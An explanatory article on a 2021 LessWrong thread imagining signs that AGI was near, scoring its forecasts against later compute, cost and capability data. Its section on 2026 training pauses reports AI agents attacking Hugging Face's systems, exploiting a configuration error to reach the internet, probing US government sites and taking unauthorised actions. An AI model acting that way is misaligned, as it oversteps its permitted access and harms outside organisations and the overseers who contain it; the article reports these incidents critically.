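# "What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?": the 2021 LessWrong question by Tomás B. and its answers

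## What did the post ask, and who wrote the answers?

*What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?* is a question Tomás B. posted in 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Tomás B. asked readers to imagine that AGI had arrived within ten years, and to write from that future about the signs that had made it obvious. His post is a few short paragraphs long. The stories, signs and predictions all come from other users, who answered with retrospectives, fictional accounts that look back from after AGI's arrival.

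On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the question is dated 12 July 2021 and has 28 comments and 56 points. That was a modest reception compared with the 195 points for a post Tomás B. made three days earlier. Other users knew him as Bjartur at the time. The name appears in one comment and in a companion question posted the day after his, and his LessWrong account address includes "bjartur-tomas".

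### The prompt

Tomás B. wanted examples for a post he was working on about scenario-based planning. A company or government using this method describes several quite different futures instead of relying on one forecast. It then looks for decisions that would work well in most of them, and for early events that would show which future is coming. He called these events "symptoms" and wanted some for the scenario in which AGI comes soon.

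Tomás B. asked readers to suppose that ten years had passed, that AGI had happened, and that they were explaining to others how obvious it should have been, looking back, that AGI was "just around the corner". He then asked which symptoms they already saw, and which they would expect over the next ten years if this scenario were the true one. He offered "bonus points" for answering in the voice of one's future self, and all three main answers are written that way. He also allowed readers to look at history from the outside, so that they could describe a future with no survivors, "even if all humans were turned into paperclips". The paperclips come from a stock example in writing about AI risk, in which a machine harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal.

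The prompt takes AGI's arrival as given, so someone who thinks AGI by 2031 is very unlikely can still describe, in good faith, how it would come about. An answer is therefore not a forecast by itself. The writers differed in what they said about their own confidence, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to score them.

### The title

The title puzzled at least one reader, who asked whether "What would it look like if AGI was near?" would do just as well. Another commenter read the extra clause as a reference to a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Elizabeth Anscombe, his student and translator, tells the story in *An Introduction to Wittgenstein's Tractatus* (1959). Wittgenstein asked her why people say it was natural to think that the sun went round the earth. She supposed it was because it looked that way. He then asked what it would have looked like if it had looked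 as if the earth turned on its axis.

The sunrise would have looked the same, since the earth does turn. The commenter concluded that when someone says "it looks as if X", meaning "and so not Y", what they see may fit Y equally well. They may not have worked out what Y would look like, or may never have considered Y. On this reading, readers would take the plainer title as a hint that AGI is far off, and would look for ways in which a world close to AGI would differ from their own. The longer title leaves open the possibility that they already live in that world. This is the commenter's guess at what Tomás B. meant, though the reader who had complained said it made the title more sympathetic.

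The allusion doesn't quite fit the planning exercise. Both theories predict a sunrise, so seeing one doesn't help in choosing between them, but a planner needs symptoms that would be less likely if AGI were far off.

### Parameters, compute and the meaning of AGI

Much of the argument in the thread is about the size of neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that error (a step called backpropagation), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-3, a language model which OpenAI released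 in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For a "dense" network, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text (words or parts of words) in the training run. Compute therefore grows with the product of size and data. One commenter on the thread worked through a case, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Anyone training a network three orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3 would probably also train it for about two orders of magnitude longer, and that comes to five orders of magnitude more compute, or 100,000 times as much.

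Parameter counts can mislead because a network with a "mixture of experts" design uses only some of its parameters on any given input, so it can have a huge count and still take fairly little compute to train. A commenter also pointed out that engineers can fit a model into a computer cluster that would need a decade or two to train it, and urged the others to drop parameters and talk only about compute. That advice applies to the longest of the retrospectives, whose writer relies almost entirely on parameter counts.

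Tomás B. did not define AGI, and the people who answered him used the word in different ways. One meant a system that can "learn and operate strategically in any domain". Another measured progress against people, first a five-year-old and then a PhD student. The discussion under the companion question, *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away?* (2021), contains a more careful attempt at a definition. It starts from AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's notion of a "virtual professional", which must, among other things, work faster than a human and cost less. One participant suggested that AGI is the same thing without the speed and cost requirements. The other agreed, assuming AGI had to be a single system rather than one that delegates the work to a network of other AIs. Conditions like these can easily affect whether someone judges that AGI has arrived.

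### The three main answers

The scale answer, the longest, is dated 12 July 2031, ten years to the day after the question. Its narrator says that researchers already had every ingredient of general intelligence by 2021 and only needed to make their networks bigger. In the story, doing so leads to AGI in 2023 and its safe use in the outside world in 2025. The narrator says most people didn't see that scale was enough because they expected progress to come from cleverer algorithms.

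In an opening note, the writer says that everything about 2021 and earlier is fact, and that everything later is what the writer would expect to see if the scenario were true. The factual part has at least one error. The writer credits DALL-E and CLIP, two systems that connect pictures with text, to Google's laboratory DeepMind, but OpenAI built both. The writer also sees "a fairly high chance of AGI in the next 10 years" and assigns "decently high probabilities" to the particular events of the story, but gives no figure for 2023 or any other year.

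The BetaStar answer is named after an invented program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its real predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaStar, needed vast computing power. In the story, a single researcher trains BetaStar on one chip in under a month, and it beats the best player in the world. The method turns out to work on almost everything else too, and companies and governments race to scale it up. The writer uses the story to illustrate "hardware overshoot", in which the world already has more computing power than AGI needs, so one better algorithm can bring a sudden jump. The writer gives a scenario like this a probability above 5%, but says a slower course, limited by hardware, is more likely.

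The chess answer is the shortest of the three and includes neither a probability nor a decisive event. Its narrator remembers how strong neural networks became at chess, and how people kept expecting an unforeseen obstacle to stop the improvement. None appeared, "not in chess, nor anywhere else". In its account, AGI arrives gradually, as the machines' lack of real understanding matters less and less in field after field.

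The thread offers one story that its writer broadly believed, another that its writer thought less likely than the alternative, and a third with no stated odds. If nothing like BetaStar ever appears, that hardly counts against someone who gave it a little over 5%. An error in the scale answer would count much more against its writer, because that answer combines confidence about the decade with a timetable. Another person, who had already written a retrospective elsewhere, replied briefly. Its theme was that computing power had been sufficient for a decade, which is close to the premise of the BetaStar story.

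One reader found the scale answer much too assertive, and less believable because everything in it happens in the easiest way. The writer replied that the assertiveness was deliberate, since the narrator lives after the event and has some hindsight bias, whereas "in our time, we can't be as certain". The writer also said that two breakthroughs in the story were made up. In one, an AI improves its model of the world by checking what the model implies. In the other, which the writer calls "purely speculative", many AI systems learn human values by practising on each other. Writing a retrospective like this is useful for getting someone to commit to particulars, but its tone doesn't show how sure the writer is.

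Both of the longer stories also end well, although the prompt had allowed for extinction. In the scale answer, DeepMind holds back its networks until it can make them safe. In the BetaStar answer, the United States wins the race, destroys its rivals' supercomputers and nuclear weapons, and sends every American a monthly cheque for $10,000. That answer's author admits to supplying a "happy ending" and calls hardware overshoot the most dangerous route to AGI. A commenter still objected that nobody had solved alignment, meaning how to make an AI pursue what people actually want, so the AI in this story would by default kill everyone as soon as it suited it. The commenter added that a future in which alignment had been solved, or had never been a problem, would be a different scenario and would need its own explanation.

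A commenter raised a similar objection to the scale answer, arguing that things will go well only if a company that cares about alignment is well ahead of its competitors, a solution exists that it can carry out before they catch up, and its leaders pick that solution over dozens of plausible wrong ones. The commenter put the chance of all three at under 1%, but added that general uncertainty about this whole model made the overall outlook somewhat less bleak.

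### The Vignettes Workshop and the companion question

The first commenter on the scale answer thanked its writer for "the sort of thing that we aimed for with Vignettes Workshop". The workshop was held online on 25 and 26 June 2021, about two weeks before Tomás B. posted his question. Kokotajlo (2021) announced it in *Vignettes workshop*, on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and organised it with Katja Grace. Participants were to write plausible histories of the future, with an emphasis on AI, and criticise the implausible parts of each other's. One of Kokotajlo's sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The writers would then revise their stories and repeat the process. The stories didn't need literary merit, and participants didn't need realistic views about the future, since the point was for people to write down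 what they believed and improve it.

Tomás B.'s exercise differs in that he fixed the ending beforehand. He did not plan a round of criticism, but the same commenter went straight on to object that events in the scale answer moved "way too quickly", and its writer defended the timetable over several replies.

Daniel Kokotajlo also wrote the companion question, which GreaterWrong lists under 13 July 2021. He asked people who thought AGI was at least twenty years away what they expected to happen in the next ten. He hypothesized that they, like people who expected AGI soon, would predict a lot of exciting AI progress during the 2020s, but nothing very dangerous or transformative. If he was right, many impressive developments would appear in both groups' predictions, and a planner could not use them to tell whether AGI was near.

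### Ten months later

Tomás B. returned to his thread after ten months, which would be around May 2022. He wrote that he had never got around to the post on scenario-based planning, "but things sure have changed in 10 months!" In April 2022, Google had announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. He did not say what had changed, so it is unclear whether he had either in mind. In a later comment, written when GPT-4 was still a rumour, he named some signs of his own and emphasised models making "large strides in coding and mathematics".

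## How did the forecast of AGI by 2023 turn out?

The forecast was wrong about the date. In 2023 nobody had a system that could learn any subject and act strategically in it, which is what the narrator of the scale answer meant by AGI. GPT-4, the strongest model of that year, wrote good prose and code but tended to lose track in tasks with many steps. The writer was still right that larger training runs would drive much of the decade's progress, but was mistaken about how to measure size and how quickly companies could pay for it.

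### Why size was supposed to be enough

The argument starts with how a network learns, by making predictions and correcting its errors. The narrator compares this to the scientific method and thinks a network trained on the whole internet would build up an accurate picture of the world.

The system must then use its predictions to act. The narrator says that a model that predicts how much of something a situation will produce can also work in reverse, finding situations that produce a lot of it. For example, an engineer with a program that scores photographs for how much they look like dogs can generate a dog picture by searching for the image with the highest score. If the same method works for plans and their results, a good enough predictor can be used to choose actions.

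In the story, the only thing AI still lacks is size. The narrator treats each parameter as equivalent to a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, and uses parameter counts to compare networks with animals. GPT (2018), with 117 million parameters, is roughly equivalent to an ant. GPT-2 (2019), with 1.5 billion, is equivalent to a bee, GPT-3, with 175 billion, to a mouse, and ZeRO-Infinity (2021), with 32 trillion, to a cat. The narrator puts the human brain at 100 trillion. On this account, all animal brains work in much the same way, and people are cleverer than mice mainly because they have more of the same machinery.

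The timetable comes from extending that line. In the forecast, networks reach 100 trillion parameters in 2022 but fall a little short of general intelligence because they lack human instincts and know only what is on the internet. A network with a quadrillion parameters, ten times as many, becomes the first AGI in 2023. Its makers don't let it act on the world because they are worried about alignment, and outsiders conclude that AI has stalled. In 2025, a new training method in which AI systems learn to work out each other's values makes the AGI safe to use.

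The animal scale had a visible problem even in 2021. It matched GPT-3 to a mouse, but the narrator says GPT-3 could already do college-level work in law and history. The explanation offered is that an animal's brain spends much of its capacity on running a body, while a network can devote all of its capacity to the question. If so, parameter count doesn't indicate a network's abilities in the way the animal comparison requires, and there is no particular reason to expect anything special at 100 trillion parameters.

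The writer thought the weakest part of the story was the step from prediction to strategy. Besides predicting, a good strategist has to know where to look for plans, how to chain actions together, and how to cope with a world that responds to them. If nothing like the story happened, the writer thought this step would be the most likely reason.

### The claims about 2021

The writer's mistake about ZeRO-Infinity badly weakens the argument, though the other mistake about 2021, over who built DALL-E and CLIP, doesn't affect it. ZeRO-Infinity is Microsoft software that spreads a model over the memory of many processors and disks. The figure of 32 trillion parameters was the size of model it could fit on a cluster of 512 graphics chips, and nobody had trained a model that large.

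When a commenter called the timetable too fast, the writer replied that networks had grown a hundredfold in each of the past two years. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was that large, but the other step, from GPT-3 to ZeRO-Infinity, never happened. The writer therefore believed that networks had to grow about threefold to reach human scale in 2022, but the largest dense language models of the time had to grow nearly 600-fold.

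The narrator also calls the paper "Reward is Enough" the closest thing humanity had to a fire alarm for AGI, "a fairly rigorous warning that existing models could scale up without limit". David Silver and three colleagues published it in 2021. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they go well, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned most. Silver and colleagues hypothesised that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities could all develop in an agent that maximises reward in a rich enough environment. They did no experiments on scaling and offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. GPT-3 had learned by predicting text, so even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't follow that a larger GPT-3 would be an AGI.

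The claim that the brain's learning method is "mathematically isomorphic to backpropagation" has more support, though the narrator states a promising hypothesis as settled knowledge. According to a theory called predictive coding, layers of cells in the brain's cortex try to predict activity in neighbouring layers and pass on the errors. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that an artificial network built this way can closely approximate backpropagation, even though each connection changes using only information available nearby. Other researchers later extended the result to more kinds of network. These results apply to mathematical models under particular conditions, and in 2021 nobody had established that the cortex learns this way.

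### The objection about cost

The first commenter on the scale answer doubted that anyone could move so fast, since companies would have to build supercomputers, write software to split the work among processors, and "convince the budget committee". The commenter estimated that a network with a quadrillion parameters would take about a million times as much compute as GPT-3, and ten times as much as a human-scale network. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, so the larger network would cost trillions. Even if better algorithms and cheaper hardware cut the cost a thousandfold by 2023, which the commenter thought very unlikely, it would still be around $10 billion, and the commenter doubted that anyone would pay that.

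The writer agreed that nobody was likely to spend trillions by 2023, but pointed out that networks had grown partly because engineers kept finding cheaper ways to run them. Microsoft designed its ZeRO software with 100-trillion-parameter networks in mind, and parts of the industry seemed to think such networks practical. The writer also recalled Nvidia, the chip company, talking about models of that size by 2023. The participant who urged everyone to count compute instead of parameters was sure that Nvidia's chief executive had meant designs that need less compute, such as mixture of experts.

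Doing so makes the objection much stronger. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in its training run (D), took

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data. They found that the two should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. To test the rule they trained Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, and it outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger and had used about the same compute. Putting D = 20 × N into the formula gives C ≈ 120 × N², so a network ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute. For 100 trillion parameters that is

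120 × (10¹⁴)² ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations,

or about four million times GPT-3's total. The quadrillion-parameter AGI of 2023 would need a hundred times more again. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the AGI would cost about $2,000 trillion at the same prices, roughly twenty times what the whole world produces in a year. A thousandfold saving would still leave a bill of $2 trillion. The commenter, working a year before the Chinchilla result, had been too kind to the forecast by two or three orders of magnitude.

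### What companies trained instead

No company came near the story's parameter counts. Google's PaLM, the largest dense language model announced in 2022, had less than a hundredth of the story's 100 trillion parameters. Most leading companies have since stopped publishing their models' parameter counts. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that the largest model his company SpaceXAI was training had 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of the story's number for 2022.

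Compute grew much faster than parameters, as the table shows. The last two rows follow the Chinchilla rule. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Musk's company, comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose public database of AI models lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Larger runs have probably followed.

| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 |
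|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | about 120 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | unpublished | unpublished | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 times |
| The story's network of 2022 | 100 trillion | 2 quadrillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | about 4 million times |
| The story's AGI of 2023 | 1 quadrillion | 20 quadrillion | 1.2 × 10³² | about 400 million times |

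Meta's Llama 3.1 has just over twice GPT-3's parameters but took over a hundred times the compute to train, because Meta used much more text. Grok 4's compute would have been enough to train a dense 100-trillion-parameter network on more than twice GPT-3's training data. So by 2025 a company could have built a network with as many parameters as the narrator says the human brain has synapses. Doing so would have wasted money, since a smaller network would have learned more from the same compute.

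According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At that rate a run of 10³⁰ operations would come around 2030, eight years late. The rate may not last, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading developers can't increase their share of it forever. They have also been making their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

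The participant who wanted to count only compute had joked about leaving a 100-trillion-parameter network to train "for the next decade or two", but a Chinchilla-style run of that size would take about sixty years even in the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of. That data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the estimate assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the training program keeps them 40% busy. GPT-4-scale runs, by contrast, have become easy to repeat. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do that many every month.

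The growth in compute came mostly from spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied, these rates roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. This fits the argument, made by the same advocate of compute in the 2021 thread, that models were stuck at GPT-3's size because nobody in charge at the relevant companies believed in scaling enough to pay for it, although far larger budgets were common in drug development and physics.

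Companies did come to believe in it, but later than in the commenter's story. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, about a hundredth of the $10 billion that the commenter had thought nobody would spend by 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training models. Epoch AI puts industry-wide investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The commenter's "trillions" no longer sounds absurd as a sum for the industry to spend over a few years, though it is still far more than any one training run costs.

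### How much of the progress came from scale?

Epoch AI concludes that scale has been the main driver of AI progress, and this part of the forecast has held up best. In 2021, only a minority believed that companies could get so far by applying more compute to fairly simple learning methods. The scale answer's further claim that no other breakthrough was necessary is harder to defend, because companies changed what they were scaling.

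In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning. A network that has already learned to predict text makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many tests, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

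"Reward is Enough" looks more plausible after this than it did in 2021, although the reward is applied to a network that has already learned a great deal from prediction. The writer's doubt was also reasonable, because a network that was excellent at predicting text turned out not to be a very good strategist. Developers improved its strategy a lot by training it on the results of its actions.

Grok 4 is some evidence that size alone does not determine how good a model is. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Grok 4's initial training on prediction used more data than any model before it, yet it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked rivals' improvements in algorithms. Extra compute seems to help most when a company already has a good method, which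 is one reason developers use so much of it on experiments before they commit to a large training run.

### "Arguably too conservative"

The writer returned to the thread in January 2023 and linked to an essay by the researcher David Rozado on the IQ of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months before. The writer had expected that level of performance in the middle of 2023, and took seeing it in January, from a system built the year before, as evidence that the model behind the story was "not merely right on track, but arguably too conservative".

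ChatGPT surprised many people, and the writer deserves some credit for expecting something like it. But an IQ score is weak evidence of general intelligence in a chatbot, because psychologists designed the tests for people, in whom a high score tends to go with many other abilities. ChatGPT was trained on far more text than any person could read, probably including many similar questions. It could do well on a test and then fail at simple arithmetic or invent a source. It also couldn't devise and carry out a strategy in any domain.

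The comment also leaves out the size of the network. In the story, networks gain their abilities by reaching 100 trillion parameters in 2022. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and nothing suggests that it was anywhere near that large. If it performed as well as the writer expected of a far larger network, then the writer was wrong about how ability depends on parameter count, and the early result is evidence against the reasoning behind the timetable. The timetable itself had also failed by the end of 2023.

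### The halt

In the story, DeepMind holds its AGI back for about two years because it can't yet trust the system's aims. The first commenter called this "way too rosy-eyed a view". Companies stopped work over safety in the summer and autumn of 2026, but only for days or weeks at a time, and only after something had gone wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

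The next pause came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found, before training of its most capable models resumed on 1 October.

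Anthropic's position shifted within a few weeks. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), thought this public disagreement with OpenAI could put the two companies on different release schedules. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

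None of this stopped the field or led to a solution to alignment like the one in the story. OpenAI restarted with better containment and closer monitoring. In August it estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the compute of the work it covered, and it still described alignment as a challenge for the whole field. The narrator thought that, apart from narrow jobs such as driving, AI could do almost nothing in the real world until it reached general intelligence, but companies were selling chatbots and coding agents years before the pauses, without waiting for a solution to alignment.

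The writer was more realistic about governments than about companies. In the discussion below the story, they thought it would be nearly impossible to persuade the US Congress or the Chinese Communist Party to slow down over alignment, and found it "disturbingly plausible" that politicians would overrule researchers who wanted to wait. In September 2026, a day after OpenAI announced its second pause, Condon reported that President Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

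## Which of the other predicted signs have appeared?

The BetaStar answer is the easiest of the retrospectives to check, because its writer listed signs of hardware overshoot. A new algorithm would match the best results on a well-studied problem with 100 to 1,000 times less compute, and experts would be able to see how it applies to other real problems. Major institutions would then start a "Manhattan Project"-style arms race to scale it up.

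### A far cheaper algorithm

BetaStar, the story's StarCraft program, combines the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, with alpha-beta pruning, the search method used by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Alpha-beta pruning looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and skips any that can't change the program's choice. StarCraft offers so many options at every moment that a computer normally can't search this way, but the story's researcher finds a way around the problem. BetaStar then beats the best human player, even when limited to half as many actions per minute.

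No known algorithm since 2021 has made a leading model 100 times cheaper to train in one step, but training has become much more efficient over several years. Researchers usually measure this by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same capability. If the saving is g-fold each year, a total saving of G takes

t = log G ÷ log g years.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the total saving reaches 100-fold in two years and 1,000-fold in three. At twofold a year, a 100-fold saving takes nearly seven years and a 1,000-fold saving takes about ten.

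Other estimates vary even more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of around threefold or fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At threefold a year, the saving since Tomás B. posted his question would be nearly 400-fold, well inside the BetaStar range, but at 1.6-fold a year it would be only about 13-fold.

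Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual algorithmic improvements from small networks one at a time and measured how much more compute each network then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, all of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions.

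The Transformer, which began replacing an older design called the LSTM in 2017, was a much larger change. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed by about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels. This makes the Transformer the closest real equivalent to BetaStar's algorithm, but Google researchers published it four years before the thread. The 350-fold estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the estimates extend to runs of 10²³.

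Much of the later gain came from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, and that model research has mainly made larger training runs possible. A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how the savings build up. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the new record of 2 minutes 20 seconds to many changes, one of which saved an estimated three seconds.

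Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 look more like a sudden jump. They show how well its models predict unseen code after pretraining, the initial training on prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigns to "chocolate". Repeating this for all n tokens in a text gives

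L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

and a lower L means better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that L fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Since L is a logarithm, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gives to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year, and is now rising by about 17%.

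OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the result came from a more efficient method or a bigger training run. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem and could apply two years of research, and computing power it already had, within a few months. That would be hardware overshoot on a small scale, with computers waiting for a method that worked. It would still be a backlog of many improvements, not one algorithm like BetaStar's. The sign as described has not appeared, though accumulated savings probably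 have reached the size it called for.

### From one problem to many

In the story, everyone immediately sees that the BetaStar method will also work for moving robots, writing CVs and beating the stock market. The narrator explains that Transformers already handled text, images, sound and video. That was true in 2021, so experts had seen part of this sign before the thread began.

The best newer candidate is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which has improved AI at more than the mathematics and programming problems it was first applied to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

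But the benefits seem to have spread unevenly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes begun that year and still in use, compares progress at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both changes had the same cause, as nostalgebraist suspects, even a leading developer needed about a year longer to get the full benefit. The method is also harder to apply to work that a computer can't check. This sign has partly appeared, but BetaStar's method needed no such adaptation.

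### A "Manhattan Project"

The narrator of the BetaStar answer describes a race in which first place "meant ruling the world", second place gave very little chance of survival, and third meant extinction. In the story, OpenAI and Google announce smarter and smarter versions a week apart, and the American government wins without saying how smart its own is.

The AI industry invests close to $1 trillion a year, far more than the original Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or a few tens of billions in today's money. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. A year later, President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission applies AI to scientific research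 and does not aim to build AGI. The European Union plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026), a small fraction of what companies invest each year.

A race exists, but the order of events differs from the story's. In the story, one discovery sets off the race, whereas the real competitors, most of them companies, started spending heavily because largely familiar methods kept improving with scale. They have continued to do so without a BetaStar. They have also begun to discuss limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at agreed levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own prediction figures. He was eager to collaborate, but noted that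 the measure ignores everything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

### From weights to exact algorithms

One sign predicted in the chess answer is "translators" that turn what a neural network has learned (the narrator's "gibberish weight tables") into exact algorithms. The idea is based on two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Leela learned by playing against itself and discovered new ideas about the game. People studied its play and wrote some of those ideas into Stockfish, which relied more on explicit rules. In the story, AI learns to do this translation better than people.

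Stockfish's developers instead replaced their hand-written rules for judging a position with a neural network. They added a small network in 2020, later trained it on data from Leela's games, and released a version without the rules in 2024. They found that copying Leela's judgement into another network worked better than translating it into rules.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have made some progress towards translating what networks do into terms people can understand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more of the related puzzles than before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One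 set of pathways estimates the size of the answer, another works out that it ends in 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95. The team's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Writing a program that could replace the network would take much more than knowing what its parts do, and people still direct most of this work. The translators have appeared only for small pieces of networks.

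AI has done much better at inventing algorithms directly, which the chess answer didn't mention. An important example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, programmers have used a method that takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October 2026, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer. In November, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026), it found that about n × √(log n) steps are enough in a standard mathematical model of such calculations. No algorithm of this kind can do better. For a million measurements, using base-two logarithms, the new formula gives about 4.5 million, compared with about 20 million for the old one. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the new algorithm could easily be no faster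 on a real computer.

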